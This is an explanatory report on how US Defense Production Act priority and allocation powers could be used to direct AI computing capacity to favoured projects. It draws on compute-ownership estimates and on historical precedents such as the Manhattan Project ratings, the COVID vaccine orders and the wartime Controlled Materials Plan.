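# Government powers to direct computing capacity to priority AI projects

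## What it means to direct computing capacity

Computing capacity, or compute, is the processing power that companies and laboratories use to train, test and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Private firms own most of it and choose their own customers. But governments have legal powers over private industry, which they might use to decide which AI projects get compute when there is not enough for all of them. Legislatures wrote most of these powers with wartime steel and aluminium in mind. In the United States, the main source of these powers is the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the President direct private industry for the national defence.

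No government is publicly known to have compelled private firms to hand computing capacity to an AI project, though states do buy compute, subsidise it and keep it from rivals. Any account of how compulsory powers would apply to an industry that rents out chips still has to rely on older cases. The physical equipment would also limit what such an order could achieve.

### Chips, buildings, power and wiring

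AI chips are processors that carry out many simple multiplications at once. The leading supplier is Nvidia, an American company. Google and Amazon have designed chips for their own data centres, and the Chinese firm Huawei sells a line called Ascend. To add up these different chips, the research group Epoch AI, which produces many of the public estimates of compute, converts them into "H100-equivalents", named after an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. As Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains, the conversion divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of the H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as 2.3 million. The unit measures only theoretical peak speed and doesn't account for the work needed to adapt software tuned for one maker's chips so that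 it runs well on another's. A government that redirected 100,000 H100-equivalents to a project might therefore find that the project could not use them for some time.

The chips sit in data centres, which Epoch AI defines as one or more buildings, usually less than 10 km apart, that share an owner or operator and run specialised AI hardware. People in the industry often measure a site in megawatts of "IT power", the electrical capacity available to the computing equipment alone. Cooling and other overheads add another 20 to 50 per cent.

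How chips are connected matters as much as how many there are. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips working together, and Somala and Bye (2026) explain in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that performance at that scale depends heavily on how fast the chips can exchange data. Nvidia links 72 chips in a single rack so that each can reach any other at full speed. Huawei, whose chips are weaker, plans systems of 8,192, with more bandwidth between near neighbours than between distant chips. For a single large training run, 50,000 chips scattered over a hundred small sites are therefore a poor substitute for 50,000 in one place, though the scattered chips would work quite well for answering users' questions.

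Developers use compute for training, research experiments and inference. In training, they adjust a model's internal numbers using large amounts of data until it performs as they want. In research experiments, they test ideas, mostly in smaller runs, before committing to a large one. In inference, they run the finished model for its users. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, research and training together took about half of the compute in 2025 and inference the other half, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Research and training had the larger share in 2024, and most of that share went to experiments rather than final training runs. An order that supported only "training" in the narrow sense would therefore miss much of the compute an AI project uses.

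### Who owns compute and who rents it

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies known as hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone had the equivalent of about five million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total.

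Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, are a different but overlapping group. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs use their parent companies' hardware, but have to share it with cloud customers and the systems that choose advertisements and posts. Epoch AI estimates their compute at the end of 2025 as follows.

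| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range | Main source of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented, chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented, chiefly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Parent company, with some rented |
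| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Own data centres |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the chips then in operation worldwide at about 16 million H100-equivalents, assuming a three-month delay between sale and use, and concludes that the five developers probably had less than half. The rest served smaller developers, recommender systems, image and video models, biology and much else. So a state that wanted more compute for a favoured project could take chips that run an advertising business rather than those of another frontier developer. This would hurt the owner's business but do little harm to AI research.

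The split between owner and user also determines who would receive an order. A government that wanted the chips on which Anthropic trains its models would in most cases have to send the order to Amazon or Google, and Google is one of Anthropic's competitors.

### Scarce, and slow to move

Compute is growing very quickly but is still scarce. Epoch AI reports that the capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. The total stock, including chips already installed, about tripled during 2025, so about two thirds of the compute in existence at the end of that year was added during it. A state that had priority for new chips, but no control over installed ones, would therefore control a good deal of compute within a year or two.

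Demand for computing capacity has grown faster than supply. The hourly price of using an AI chip rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI names OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely causes. OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 budget. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, advanced packaging, the step that joins the parts of a chip into one unit, and high-bandwidth memory limited chip production in 2025, rather than the chips' logic circuits. A government cannot increase the supply of either by issuing an order to a cloud company.

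Nobody can move a large cluster quickly either, because the chips are of little use until somebody has built a similar site to house them. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) uses satellite images and company filings to reconstruct the history of one fast project, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 site in Memphis, Tennessee. Workers began clearing land in February 2025, and the first cluster came online in October. By June 2026 the site held about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. To get power quickly, the company installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, and it added batteries and several arrays of cooling equipment.

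A data center's tenant can change quickly. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an older site with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 from a direct competitor for up to $15 billion a year. The chips stayed in place and ran a different company's work. A compulsory order would presumably do much the same thing without the owner's consent, and perhaps at a different price.

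### The largest site and the gap with China

By late November 2026, Colossus 2 had grown to 1,246 megawatts of IT power and about 1.475 million H100-equivalents, making it the largest known AI data centre by both measures in Epoch AI's listing. Three weeks earlier, Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had ranked first by power. The ranking is not very reliable, since Epoch AI warns in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that about one power estimate in five is off by a factor of more than 1.4. Epoch AI found a clearer trend in the record for computing capacity at one site, which has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

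China is far behind on every measure of this kind. One of its largest AI data centres, Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, put that at 7 per cent of Colossus 2, based on an earlier figure for the American site. The newer figure lowers the share to about 5.5 per cent. The gap in chip production is similar. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026, each with about a seventh of the performance, which amounts to roughly a twenty-fifth of the compute.

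Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about a million H100-equivalents. The estimate excludes smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. The Russian trade site ServerNews, in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relays a report in the South China Morning Post that foreign cloud services give China the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, with 2.8 million to come by the end of 2027. If that is right, renting roughly doubles the computing capacity Chinese firms can use. But the rented chips are abroad, where Beijing could not requisition them and another government could cut off access.

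### Five ways for a state to steer compute

Suppose a cloud company runs 100,000 AI chips, all rented to commercial customers, and a government wants some of them for an AI project of its choosing.

The simplest way for a government to direct computing capacity is to pay for it. It can rent 20,000 chips at the going rate when a tenant leaves, or finance a new data centre, without compelling anyone. China's Eastern Data, Western Computing programme is a state effort to increase the supply. According to *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), the programme aimed to bring national capacity to 300 exaflops, or 300 billion billion operations per second, in 2025.

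Under a priority order, the government, or a contractor working for it, orders the 20,000 chips with a legal rating that requires the company to perform that contract before its others. The company still gets paid. Some commercial customers have to wait or go elsewhere, but the government does not choose which ones, and the order does not cover the other 80,000 chips.

Under an allocation order, the government decides how to divide computing capacity among users. It might assign 60,000 chips to the AI project and 25,000 to hospitals and universities, and leave 15,000 for commercial tenants. It can do this without buying any of the capacity. This is much more intrusive than moving one customer to the front of the queue, because officials have to judge the competing claims of users with whom they have no contract.

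Seizure, or requisition, takes the data centre or its use from the company, normally with compensation. The state or its appointees would then run all 100,000 chips. It could be hard to work out whom to compensate, because, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes, a data centre developer or outside investors may own part of the compute jointly with the technology company, and a cluster may be collateral for debt.

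Denial restricts someone else's supply, for example when the government forbids the company to rent to certain foreign customers or forbids a manufacturer to sell to them. American export controls are the main current case. They restrict sales to China of the advanced lithography machines that print the densest chips, and Somala and Bye regard them as a central reason why Huawei is unlikely to catch up before 2030. Any capacity that denial frees at home goes to the highest bidder unless the government adds one of the other measures.

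These can be hard to tell apart in practice. A company that expects a priority order may sign a contract before one arrives, and outsiders then see only a purchase. So it helps to distinguish what governments have ordered from what they have threatened and what someone has only proposed.

### Why safety research needs compute too

An order that gives a project more chips does not determine how the project uses them. Alignment research and interpretability research need the same hardware as work to make models more capable. Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Interpretability research is the study of what happens inside a model and why it produces its outputs. Nobody can read this directly from the model, because it consists of billions of numbers set by training rather than written by programmers.

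Alignment and interpretability research both require computing capacity. To learn whether a training method makes a model more honest, researchers may train several versions that differ in one respect and then run each through thousands of test conversations. In interpretability, a common procedure is to feed a model a great deal of text, record the internal signals that each passage produces, and train a second network to sort those signals into patterns a person can recognise. The computing needed tends to rise with the size of the model. A result on a small model may not hold for the large one that people use, so researchers also need time on the big clusters, which are also in demand for training new models and serving paying customers.

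Directing compute to a favoured project therefore raises three questions. The first is which of these orders a government may legally give, to whom and within what limits. The second is what happens when orders concentrate most of a country's leading compute and talent in a single AI effort. The third is how race pressure affects the work of making these systems safe, since the most likely motive for such an order is competition with a rival. Race pressure is the incentive to move faster and take less care because someone else may get there first.

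## Priority orders: putting a government contract first

The priority order is the only compulsory way to steer industry that American officials use routinely. Its legal basis is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in September 1950 to meet the industrial needs of the Korean War. Congress has since renewed parts of the Act at least 53 times, according to the Congressional Research Service's briefing *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

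### Three titles and a broad definition

Three of the Act's original seven titles remain. Title I lets the President put some contracts ahead of others and allocate scarce goods among users. Title III lets the President lend, subsidise and buy to expand production. Title VII contains the definitions, the expiry date and some separate powers, such as collecting information from businesses and blocking certain corporate transactions. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the information power to make AI developers report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

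All three titles depend on the term "national defense", which the Act defines far more broadly than military supply. The definition covers energy production, homeland security, space, stockpiling and emergency preparedness, and since 2003 it has also included the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. Presidents have used the Act for products as different as missiles and baby formula. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) also lists its use for clean energy under Biden, and for minerals and natural gas under Trump. In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow objects that an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" lets administrations of both parties subsidise the industries they favour.

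An AI project run for the armed forces easily fits this definition. A civilian project would need more justification, most likely that it protects critical infrastructure.

### How a rated order works

The priorities power comes from the first half of a sentence in *Priority in contracts and orders*, 50 U.S.C. 4511(a). The President may require that contracts he considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" take priority over any others, and may require anyone he finds capable of performing such a contract to accept it. Employment contracts are exempt, so the government can use this power to demand a company's chips but not to make its engineers work for the government.

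The President delegates this power through Executive Order 13603 of 2012, which divides it among departments by type of resource. Separate departments handle energy, food, health resources, civil transport and water, and the Commerce Department handles everything else, which would include chips and cloud computing. Commerce's regulation, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System (15 C.F.R. part 700), lets the Defense Department and a few other agencies place rated orders for approved programmes. Their contractors then place rated orders of their own. An AI company with a rated defence contract could therefore use the rating to get compute from a cloud company that competes with it.

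A valid rated order needs a rating, a specific delivery date, a signature and a statement that the order is for national defence use. "As soon as possible" does not count as a date. The ordinary rating, DO, puts an order ahead of all unrated orders. The higher rating, DX, puts it ahead of DO orders too and is for programmes of the highest national priority. At the Defense Department, only the Secretary or the Deputy Secretary can grant a DX rating. The department gave one to mine-resistant vehicles in 2007, when roadside bombs were killing American troops in Iraq.

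A firm that receives a rated order must normally accept it, and may not charge more or impose worse terms than it would for a comparable unrated order. The exceptions are in section 700.13 of the regulation. In some cases the firm has to refuse:

- It cannot deliver by the date in the order. It must then offer the earliest date it can meet, and it may not give its unrated or lower-rated orders as the reason for the delay.
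- The new order would interfere with a rated order of equal or higher rank that the firm has already accepted. Here too it must offer the earliest possible date.

In others it may refuse if it wishes, unless Commerce directs otherwise:

- The buyer will not meet the firm's regular terms of sale or payment.
- The firm does not supply the item or perform the service.
- The firm makes the item or provides the service only for its own use and has sold none in the past two years.
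- The buyer is a private company that itself makes the item or performs the service.

The firm ordinarily has 15 working days to answer a DO order and ten to answer a DX order.

The own-use exception matters a good deal for compute because some of the largest clusters serve only their owners. A company that had never rented out computing capacity could refuse a rated order for its cluster, but one that has sold some must accept rated orders up to the amount it sold in the past two years. SpaceXAI, which rented all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic in 2026, would presumably have to accept orders for at least that much. Renting out spare capacity therefore exposes a company to rated orders that it could refuse if it left the chips idle.

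The rating also passes down the supply chain. If the cloud company needs extra network switches to fill the order, it must buy them with a rated order of its own, and the switch maker must do the same for components. American law does not oblige foreign suppliers to give these orders priority, but the Defense Department has arrangements with several allied governments under which firms in those countries may agree to do so.

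The penalties for disobeying a priority order are small. A wilful violation carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be negligible for a hyperscaler, though the prison term might be more of a deterrent to its executives. The government can also ask a court to order compliance.

Protection from lawsuits probably does more to make companies comply. The law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* explains that section 707 of the Act protects a contractor from claims by commercial customers whose orders it delays to fill a rated one. This protection applies even if a court later finds the rated order invalid. A cloud company that doubted an order's legality would therefore risk little by complying, and the customer whose order was delayed would bear the loss.

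Ratings are very common. The usual figure for the Defense Department is about 300,000 rated orders a year. Haynes Boone cites a count by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, of more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders across all agencies in fiscal years 2018 to 2024, or roughly 357,000 a year. But the Defense Department routinely gives most of its purchases a DO rating, and a supplier with enough stock for everyone can fill a rated order without delaying other customers. The figures show that firms are used to the system, but they are little evidence of how firms would react to an order that forced them to evict a large customer.

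### When the President must make findings first

Section 4511(b) limits these powers by requiring the President to find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption and hardship in the civilian market. Readers disagree about how far this limit extends. The Congressional Research Service treats the findings as a condition for any use of Title I.

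The text requires the findings only when the government uses its powers "to control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market". The section's history in the U.S. Code supports this narrower reading, because in 1953 Congress kept the priorities power for defence production and largely ended it for the civilian market, except in cases of special hardship. Ordinary practice also supports it, since no President makes findings before each of several hundred thousand orders a year.

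If the narrower reading is right, a rated order for part of one cluster needs no presidential finding. Orders that took half the capacity of all five hyperscalers might well amount to controlling general distribution, which would require findings. Even then, the findings might not be hard to make. On 18 March 2020, five days after declaring a national emergency over COVID-19, President Trump made them for protective equipment and ventilators in a single sentence of an executive order.

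### The Manhattan Project's ratings

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the obvious precedent for giving one technical project priority across a nation's industry. Its priority ratings came from wartime statutes that predate the DPA, and the rating scale had more levels than today's. Ordinary military ratings ran from AA-1 down to AA-4, with a special AAA rating for emergencies.

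In the summer of 1942 the Manhattan Project received a priority rating of only AA-3, because the Army reserved the two higher grades for essential weapons and equipment. General Leslie Groves took charge in September and, on the 19th, asked Donald Nelson, chairman of the War Production Board, for authority to issue AAA ratings whenever the project needed them. Nelson refused, then gave way when Groves threatened to take the matter to the President. Groves promised to use the rating sparingly.

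For the Manhattan Project, an AAA rating was too high for routine purchases, and AA-3 was too low to get them on time. Groves did not obtain AA-1 as the project's standing rating until 1 July 1944, after much of the construction was done. The project tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945. It succeeded with an ordinary rating for most purposes and an emergency rating for particular bottlenecks. It also had about two billion dollars to spend, and we cannot separate the effect of the ratings from that of the money using the surviving records.

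A priority rating also could not increase the supply of a scarce material. Copper was so short in 1942 that the Manhattan Project borrowed more than 14,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind the magnets of its uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. A DX rating would likewise move a project to the front of the queue for chips but would not increase the number of chips available.

### The vaccine contracts of 2020 and 2021

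The COVID-19 vaccines are a closer parallel, because the scarce resource was often time on another company's production line. An executive order on 18 March 2020 gave the Department of Health and Human Services the power to prioritize contracts for health resources, and a second order on 27 March extended that power to the Department of Homeland Security. From that summer, federal agencies attached ratings to contracts with vaccine makers, who could then place rated orders for glass vials, filters and factory time.

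On 5 February 2021 the Biden administration announced that it would use the Act to give Pfizer priority for filling pumps and filtration equipment. Later that month Pfizer told Congress that it expected to raise weekly shipments from 4–5 million doses at the start of February to more than 13 million by mid-March. The company also credited new production lines, faster testing and permission to count six doses in each vial instead of five. The ratings helped with specific shortages, but nobody has shown how much of the increase they caused.

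Some of the harms are easier to trace. Horizon Therapeutics sold Tepezza, a drug for a disease that can damage the eyes, and relied on the contract manufacturer Catalent to fill its vials. In December 2020 Horizon announced that it would run short of the drug because rated vaccine orders had taken its slots at Catalent. Supply did not resume until spring 2021. Horizon had a valid contract and had done nothing wrong. A cloud customer would be in a similar position if the government wanted the chips it was renting.

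Priority ratings also affected manufacturers abroad. In April 2021 the head of the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker by volume, publicly asked President Biden to lift what he called an embargo on raw materials. American officials denied that there was an export ban, but a supplier that fills rated orders first may have nothing left to export. On 3 June 2021 the administration withdrew the ratings for three vaccines that the United States was not yet using (AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi) so that suppliers could decide whom to serve.

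### A rated order for 50,000 chips

A hypothetical cloud company rents out all 100,000 chips in its cluster. An AI developer has 60,000 for a training run, other commercial customers have 30,000, and a defence contractor has the remaining 10,000 under a DO order that the cloud company accepted last year.

The Defense Department now places a DO order for 50,000 chips for 90 days. The company cannot use its unrated contracts as a reason to refuse, even though the cluster is full. If it cannot otherwise meet the date, the regulation requires it to divert services it already provides to unrated customers. It must not take capacity from the defence contractor, whose order has the same rating and came first.

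The regulation doesn't rank the unrated customers, so the company chooses which of them to displace. It could cut all of them in proportion, but a project that needs 50,000 well-connected chips will get more use from a single block, and only the developer has a block that large. If the company takes the chips from the developer, the developer saves its half-trained model and continues, if it can, on a sixth of its former capacity.

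A month later, the company receives a DX order for 60,000 chips for 30 days, which outranks all its other orders. The company must first use the remaining 40,000 chips of unrated capacity, then take 20,000 from a DO order. Between orders of equal rank, the regulation gives priority to the one with the earlier delivery date. The contractor's service was due first, so it keeps its chips and the newer DO order loses them.

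| Customer | At the start | After the DO order | After the DX order |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer, unrated | 60,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Other commercial customers, unrated | 30,000 | 30,000 | 0 |
| Defence contractor, earlier DO order | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Defense Department, new DO order | 0 | 50,000 | 30,000 |
| DX order | 0 | 0 | 60,000 |

When the DX order ends, the 20,000 chips go back to the newer DO order. By then that order has lost 600,000 of its 4.5 million chip-days, or about 13 per cent. The company has to tell the department as soon as it foresees this shortfall.

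The company has some grounds for resisting. If it needs two weeks to remove a tenant's data and reconfigure the network, it must refuse an earlier start and offer the date it can meet. It must also refuse a start date for a 95,000-chip DO order if meeting it would take any of the contractor's 10,000 chips. It may decline to train the government's model if it only rents out chips, and it may insist on its normal payment terms. The DO order comes to 108 million chip-hours, or $270 million at an illustrative price of $2.50 an hour, and a department without that money cannot use a rating to get the chips.

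The parties may also dispute who the supplier is. If a tenant leases an entire site and controls access to it, the owner might argue that it has no capacity left to provide and that the government should send the order to the tenant. The tenant could then claim the own-use exception. The outcome may depend on whether a court treats the arrangement as a continuing service or as a lease that has already handed over the property. No court is publicly known to have decided this question for cloud computing.

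### Dodge's case that the Act reaches AI chips

Dodge (2024) makes the fullest argument for applying the Act to AI hardware in *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*, a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research group. Dodge wants the government to own a public cloud that agencies, and eventually outside researchers, could use instead of the large technology companies' clouds. Dodge argues that a President could start one without new legislation by buying graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most used for AI.

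Under Title III the President may buy an "industrial resource" or a "critical technology item" for government use. Dodge argues that GPUs probably qualify as either, since military AI depends on them. The Act's definition of critical infrastructure has included "cyber-based" systems since 2003, and a 2013 presidential directive made information technology one of 16 critical sectors. In the 1980s the Reagan administration used the Act to support research on machine intelligence and microelectronics.

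Title I then lets the government put its contract first. Dodge and the Congressional Research Service both read 4511(b) as requiring certain findings before the government can use this power, and Dodge thinks the GPU shortage would support them. The precedent is the baby formula shortage of 2022, when the Biden administration found that a lack of ingredients threatened a supply chain essential to the national defence. If that shortage qualified, a shortage of AI chips seems likely to qualify too.

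This argument is persuasive for chips in general. The Act covers services as well as goods, so the argument also extends fairly naturally to rented compute, which Dodge does not discuss. It is weaker on the purpose of the order. The Act refers to protecting and restoring critical infrastructure, and a new cloud meant to increase competition does not obviously do either. Dodge answers that private clouds are vulnerable to cyberattack, which might justify a secure government system but hardly one for outside researchers. The paper also relies on a passage in the Act's findings that favours renewable energy, arguing that AI can help to site wind farms, but that passage grants no powers.

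Funding is also limited. Congress put $588 million into the DPA Fund, which pays for purchases under the Act, in fiscal year 2024. At Dodge's upper price of $30,000 for an Nvidia H100, that would buy about 19,600 chips, not counting servers, buildings or power. Those chips would provide little more than 1 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2. The budget may grow, as the Defense Department has asked for about $30.4 billion in DPA funding for fiscal year 2027, but the largest items listed are chemicals, minerals and munitions.

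The order would also do little to relieve the shortage, because a rating does not bind the factories in Taiwan that make most of Nvidia's chips or the South Korean companies that supply much of the memory. Nvidia would have to serve the government first from whatever arrived, and other customers would wait longer. Dodge accepts that some private users would lose out, citing a Government Accountability Office report that gave makers of lifesaving medical equipment as an example.

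No administration has adopted the proposal. The Defense Department's threat in 2026 to use the Act against Anthropic concerned the company's models, not its chips.

### An Act about to expire again

On 5 December 2026 the powers described here were in force but due to expire six days later. Nearly all of the Act lapses unless Congress renews it, and recent renewals have been short.

The Act's main authorities expired on 30 September 2025. President Trump signed a law reviving them on 12 November (Congressional Research Service, *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)*, 2025). That law ran to 30 January 2026, and the annual defence bill then extended the Act to 30 September 2026. Section 2004 of a stopgap funding law moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 1 September 2026). The Senate passed that law by 90 votes to 6 and the House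 by 370 to 48 (Smith, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*, 2026), and the President signed it on 2 September.

The law firm Haynes Boone explains that after a lapse, companies must still perform rated contracts placed before the expiry date, and that the protection from lawsuits never expires. Agencies can't place new rated contracts or add ratings to old ones during a lapse, but they can arguably still issue new orders under a standing rated contract, which sets terms in advance and leaves quantities for later. The Defense Department has bought cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle through a standing contract since December 2022. If such a contract carried a rating, the department might be able to use it to order compute even during a lapse.

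Congress is also considering a longer renewal, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688), which would extend the Defense Production Act to 30 September 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate. The bill would limit Title I to national emergencies declared by the President, declared natural disasters and public health emergencies. The Congressional Research Service concludes that this could restrict the President's use of the priorities power generally.

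The text the committee approved, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), suggests a smaller change. It puts the new conditions in 4511(b), next to the existing findings. On the narrower reading, they would then apply only to control of the civilian market, so an ordinary DO order for a military AI project would need no declared emergency. Even on the wider reading, a President could declare an emergency, as Presidents have done dozens of times. The bill would also remove the words "or appropriate" from 4511(a), leaving only orders that the President considers "necessary". It would limit control of the civilian market to a year, with one possible extension of 180 days, and raise the maximum fine from $10,000 to $100,000.

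Another clause in the same bill would make Title I easier to use by letting agencies waive or revise their own priorities regulations to speed up the purchase of "critical technologies". If that term covers AI chips or cloud computing, an agency could set aside the rules under which a cloud company can refuse an order.

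## Allocation orders: dividing scarce capacity among users

Unlike a priority order, which always applies to a contract, an allocation order doesn't require a purchase. If a bank and a film studio both rent chips from Microsoft, officials could cut the studio's share and leave the bank's alone without renting any themselves.

The same sentence in section 4511(a) of the U.S. Code that creates priority orders also allows the President to "allocate materials, services, and facilities" "in such manner, upon such conditions ..." as the President considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Baker (2021), in *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls this language "broad, if not breathtaking". Baker, a former judge who teaches law, suspects that the breadth of the power makes Presidents hesitate to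 use it.

### What the President must find

The President must make two findings under section 4511(b) before using this power to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defence. The second is that meeting defence needs in any other way would disrupt the normal market badly enough to cause "appreciable hardship".

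The President may take control of the whole market for a material if leaving it uncontrolled would cause appreciable hardship. Suppose the armed forces need 40 per cent of a metal. They could get it with rated orders, but some civilian factories would then lose all their metal while others lost none. If that would cause appreciable hardship, the President could spread the shortage among the factories.

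A scarcity of compute would be fairly easy to show in 2026, because rental prices rose by about 30 per cent in a few months. Hardship depends on how much compute the government wants. A project that needed 1 per cent of the country's chips could hardly dislocate the national market, so it would give the President little reason to control the rest.

### Rented compute as a material, a service or a facility

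Section 4511(a) covers "materials", "services" and "facilities", and rented compute arguably fits all three as the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* defines them. "Materials" include articles, components and products, along with services "ancillary to the use" of them. A chip is plainly an article, and keeping it running for a tenant looks like an ancillary service. "Services" include any effort that a national defence programme needs. "Facilities" are buildings and other improvements to land, except farms, places of worship and private homes, together with services relating to their use. A data centre is a building, and renting out the computers in it is arguably a service relating to its use.

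The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the rest of the executive branch on the law, recently read these definitions very broadly. Its opinion *Preemptive Effect of Defense Production Act Order on State Law* (2026) concluded that the oil in a California pipeline was a material, the pipeline a facility, and producing and moving the oil a service. The opinion also rejects the objection that to "allocate" means only to share out what already exists. It reasons that the President may allocate "productive capacity itself" because the Act covers services, which include the effort of production. By the same reasoning, the government could order a cloud company to bring idle chips into use. Courts do not have to follow the opinion, but officials who wanted to allocate compute would cite it.

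The choice of word matters more for the findings, because section 4511(b) mentions only "any material". The general allocation power covered materials and facilities until 1991, when Congress added services. The same law rewrote a separate power over energy supplies, in section 4511(c), so that its findings apply to "materials, services, and facilities", but it did not change section 4511(b). A court might infer that Congress meant to exclude services from the findings requirement in 4511(b). The President could then allocate every rented chip in the country without making the findings, but would still need them to control chip sales.

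That would be an odd result, and there are reasons to doubt it. The Act defines materials to include ancillary services. President Trump's March 2020 order making the findings for medical supplies also let the health secretary control the distribution of "applicable services" in the civilian market. Those findings took only one sentence, so a cautious administration would probably make them for compute whether or not the law required it.

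### Set-asides, directives and allotments

The Commerce Department would normally write an allocation order for chips or cloud computing. Its rules, in the eCFR's *Allocation Actions*, treat allocation as a last resort. The department may use it only when priority orders cannot meet defence needs, or when they would severely disrupt the supply available to the ordinary economy for a prolonged period. There are three kinds of order:

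- A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for rated orders that have not yet arrived.
- A directive requires a company to do something or to stop doing it. It can reduce production, forbid the use of particular facilities, or divert them from one purpose to another.
- An allotment sets the maximum quantity that may go to a specific use.

Before issuing any of these, the department must draw up a plan that names the resources and suppliers involved, gives the share of capacity that will go to each purpose, and assesses the effect on civilian customers. The plan must also include a written determination that the project serves the national defence. The Secretary of Defense would make that determination for a military AI project, and the Secretary of Homeland Security would make it for most civilian ones. If the order would control the general distribution of a material in the civilian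 market, the Secretary of Commerce must make the two findings in writing and send them through two White House advisers for the President's approval.

Companies have less room to refuse an allocation order than a priority order. The allocation rules list no grounds for refusal and make no exception for a company that uses a facility only for itself. An AI developer that had never rented out its cluster could refuse a rated order but would have to obey a directive. A company that cannot comply in full must explain why at once and do as much as it can in the meantime. Companies may not raise their prices because of the order.

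To protect the market, the department must also spread the burden equitably among suppliers and may not make any of them give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. Nor may it ration at the retail level. *Regulating the Flow of Materials*, the official history, recounts how the government rationed gasoline, shoes, meat and processed food at that level during the Second World War. A developer that rents 100,000 chips is surely not a retail customer, but it is unclear whether a student who rents one through a website is.

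### The Controlled Materials Plan

The main precedent for allocating an industrial input across a whole economy is the Controlled Materials Plan, which the War Production Board used to divide steel, copper and aluminium during the Second World War.

The Board had first relied on priority ratings. A rating determines which of two orders is filled first, but officials can rate more orders than the mills can fill. Time magazine described July 1942 as the month when separate bottlenecks merged into a general shortage of raw materials, just as the Board was finally learning how much industry needed. That month, shortages of steel plate, glass, valves and turbines forced cuts to the shipbuilding programme.

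The Board's next attempt, the Production Requirements Plan, had each factory apply to it directly for metal. Officials faced a mass of separate applications and could not easily tell which factory's bolts were going into which tanks. According to Time, the scheme strangled itself in red tape. Ferdinand Eberstadt, a banker who had joined the Board that September, produced the replacement in six weeks. His plan passed metal down from the military programmes to their suppliers, in four steps each quarter:

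1. Each "claimant agency" estimated how much steel, copper and aluminium its programmes needed. There were fourteen, including the War and Navy Departments, the Maritime Commission and, for civilians, the Office of Civilian Supply.
2. The Board compared the claims with the expected supply, cut them until they fitted, and gave each agency an allotment.
3. The agencies divided their allotments among their main contractors, who passed shares on to their own suppliers.
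4. Buyers gave the mills an allotment number with each order, much as they might write a cheque on an account.

A shipyard allotted 10,000 tons of steel might pass 1,000 tons to the maker of its turbines. It then had 9,000 tons for hulls and could not promise the other 1,000 to anyone else. If 9,000 tons was too little, the yard or the Navy had to build fewer ships, and they knew this before the quarter began rather than halfway through it.

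This system had several advantages over ratings. Claims could not exceed supply. The Board negotiated with fourteen agencies instead of thousands of factories, and the agencies, which knew their own programmes, made most of the detailed choices. Nearly every weapon needed at least one of the three metals, so by controlling the metals the Board indirectly controlled much other production.

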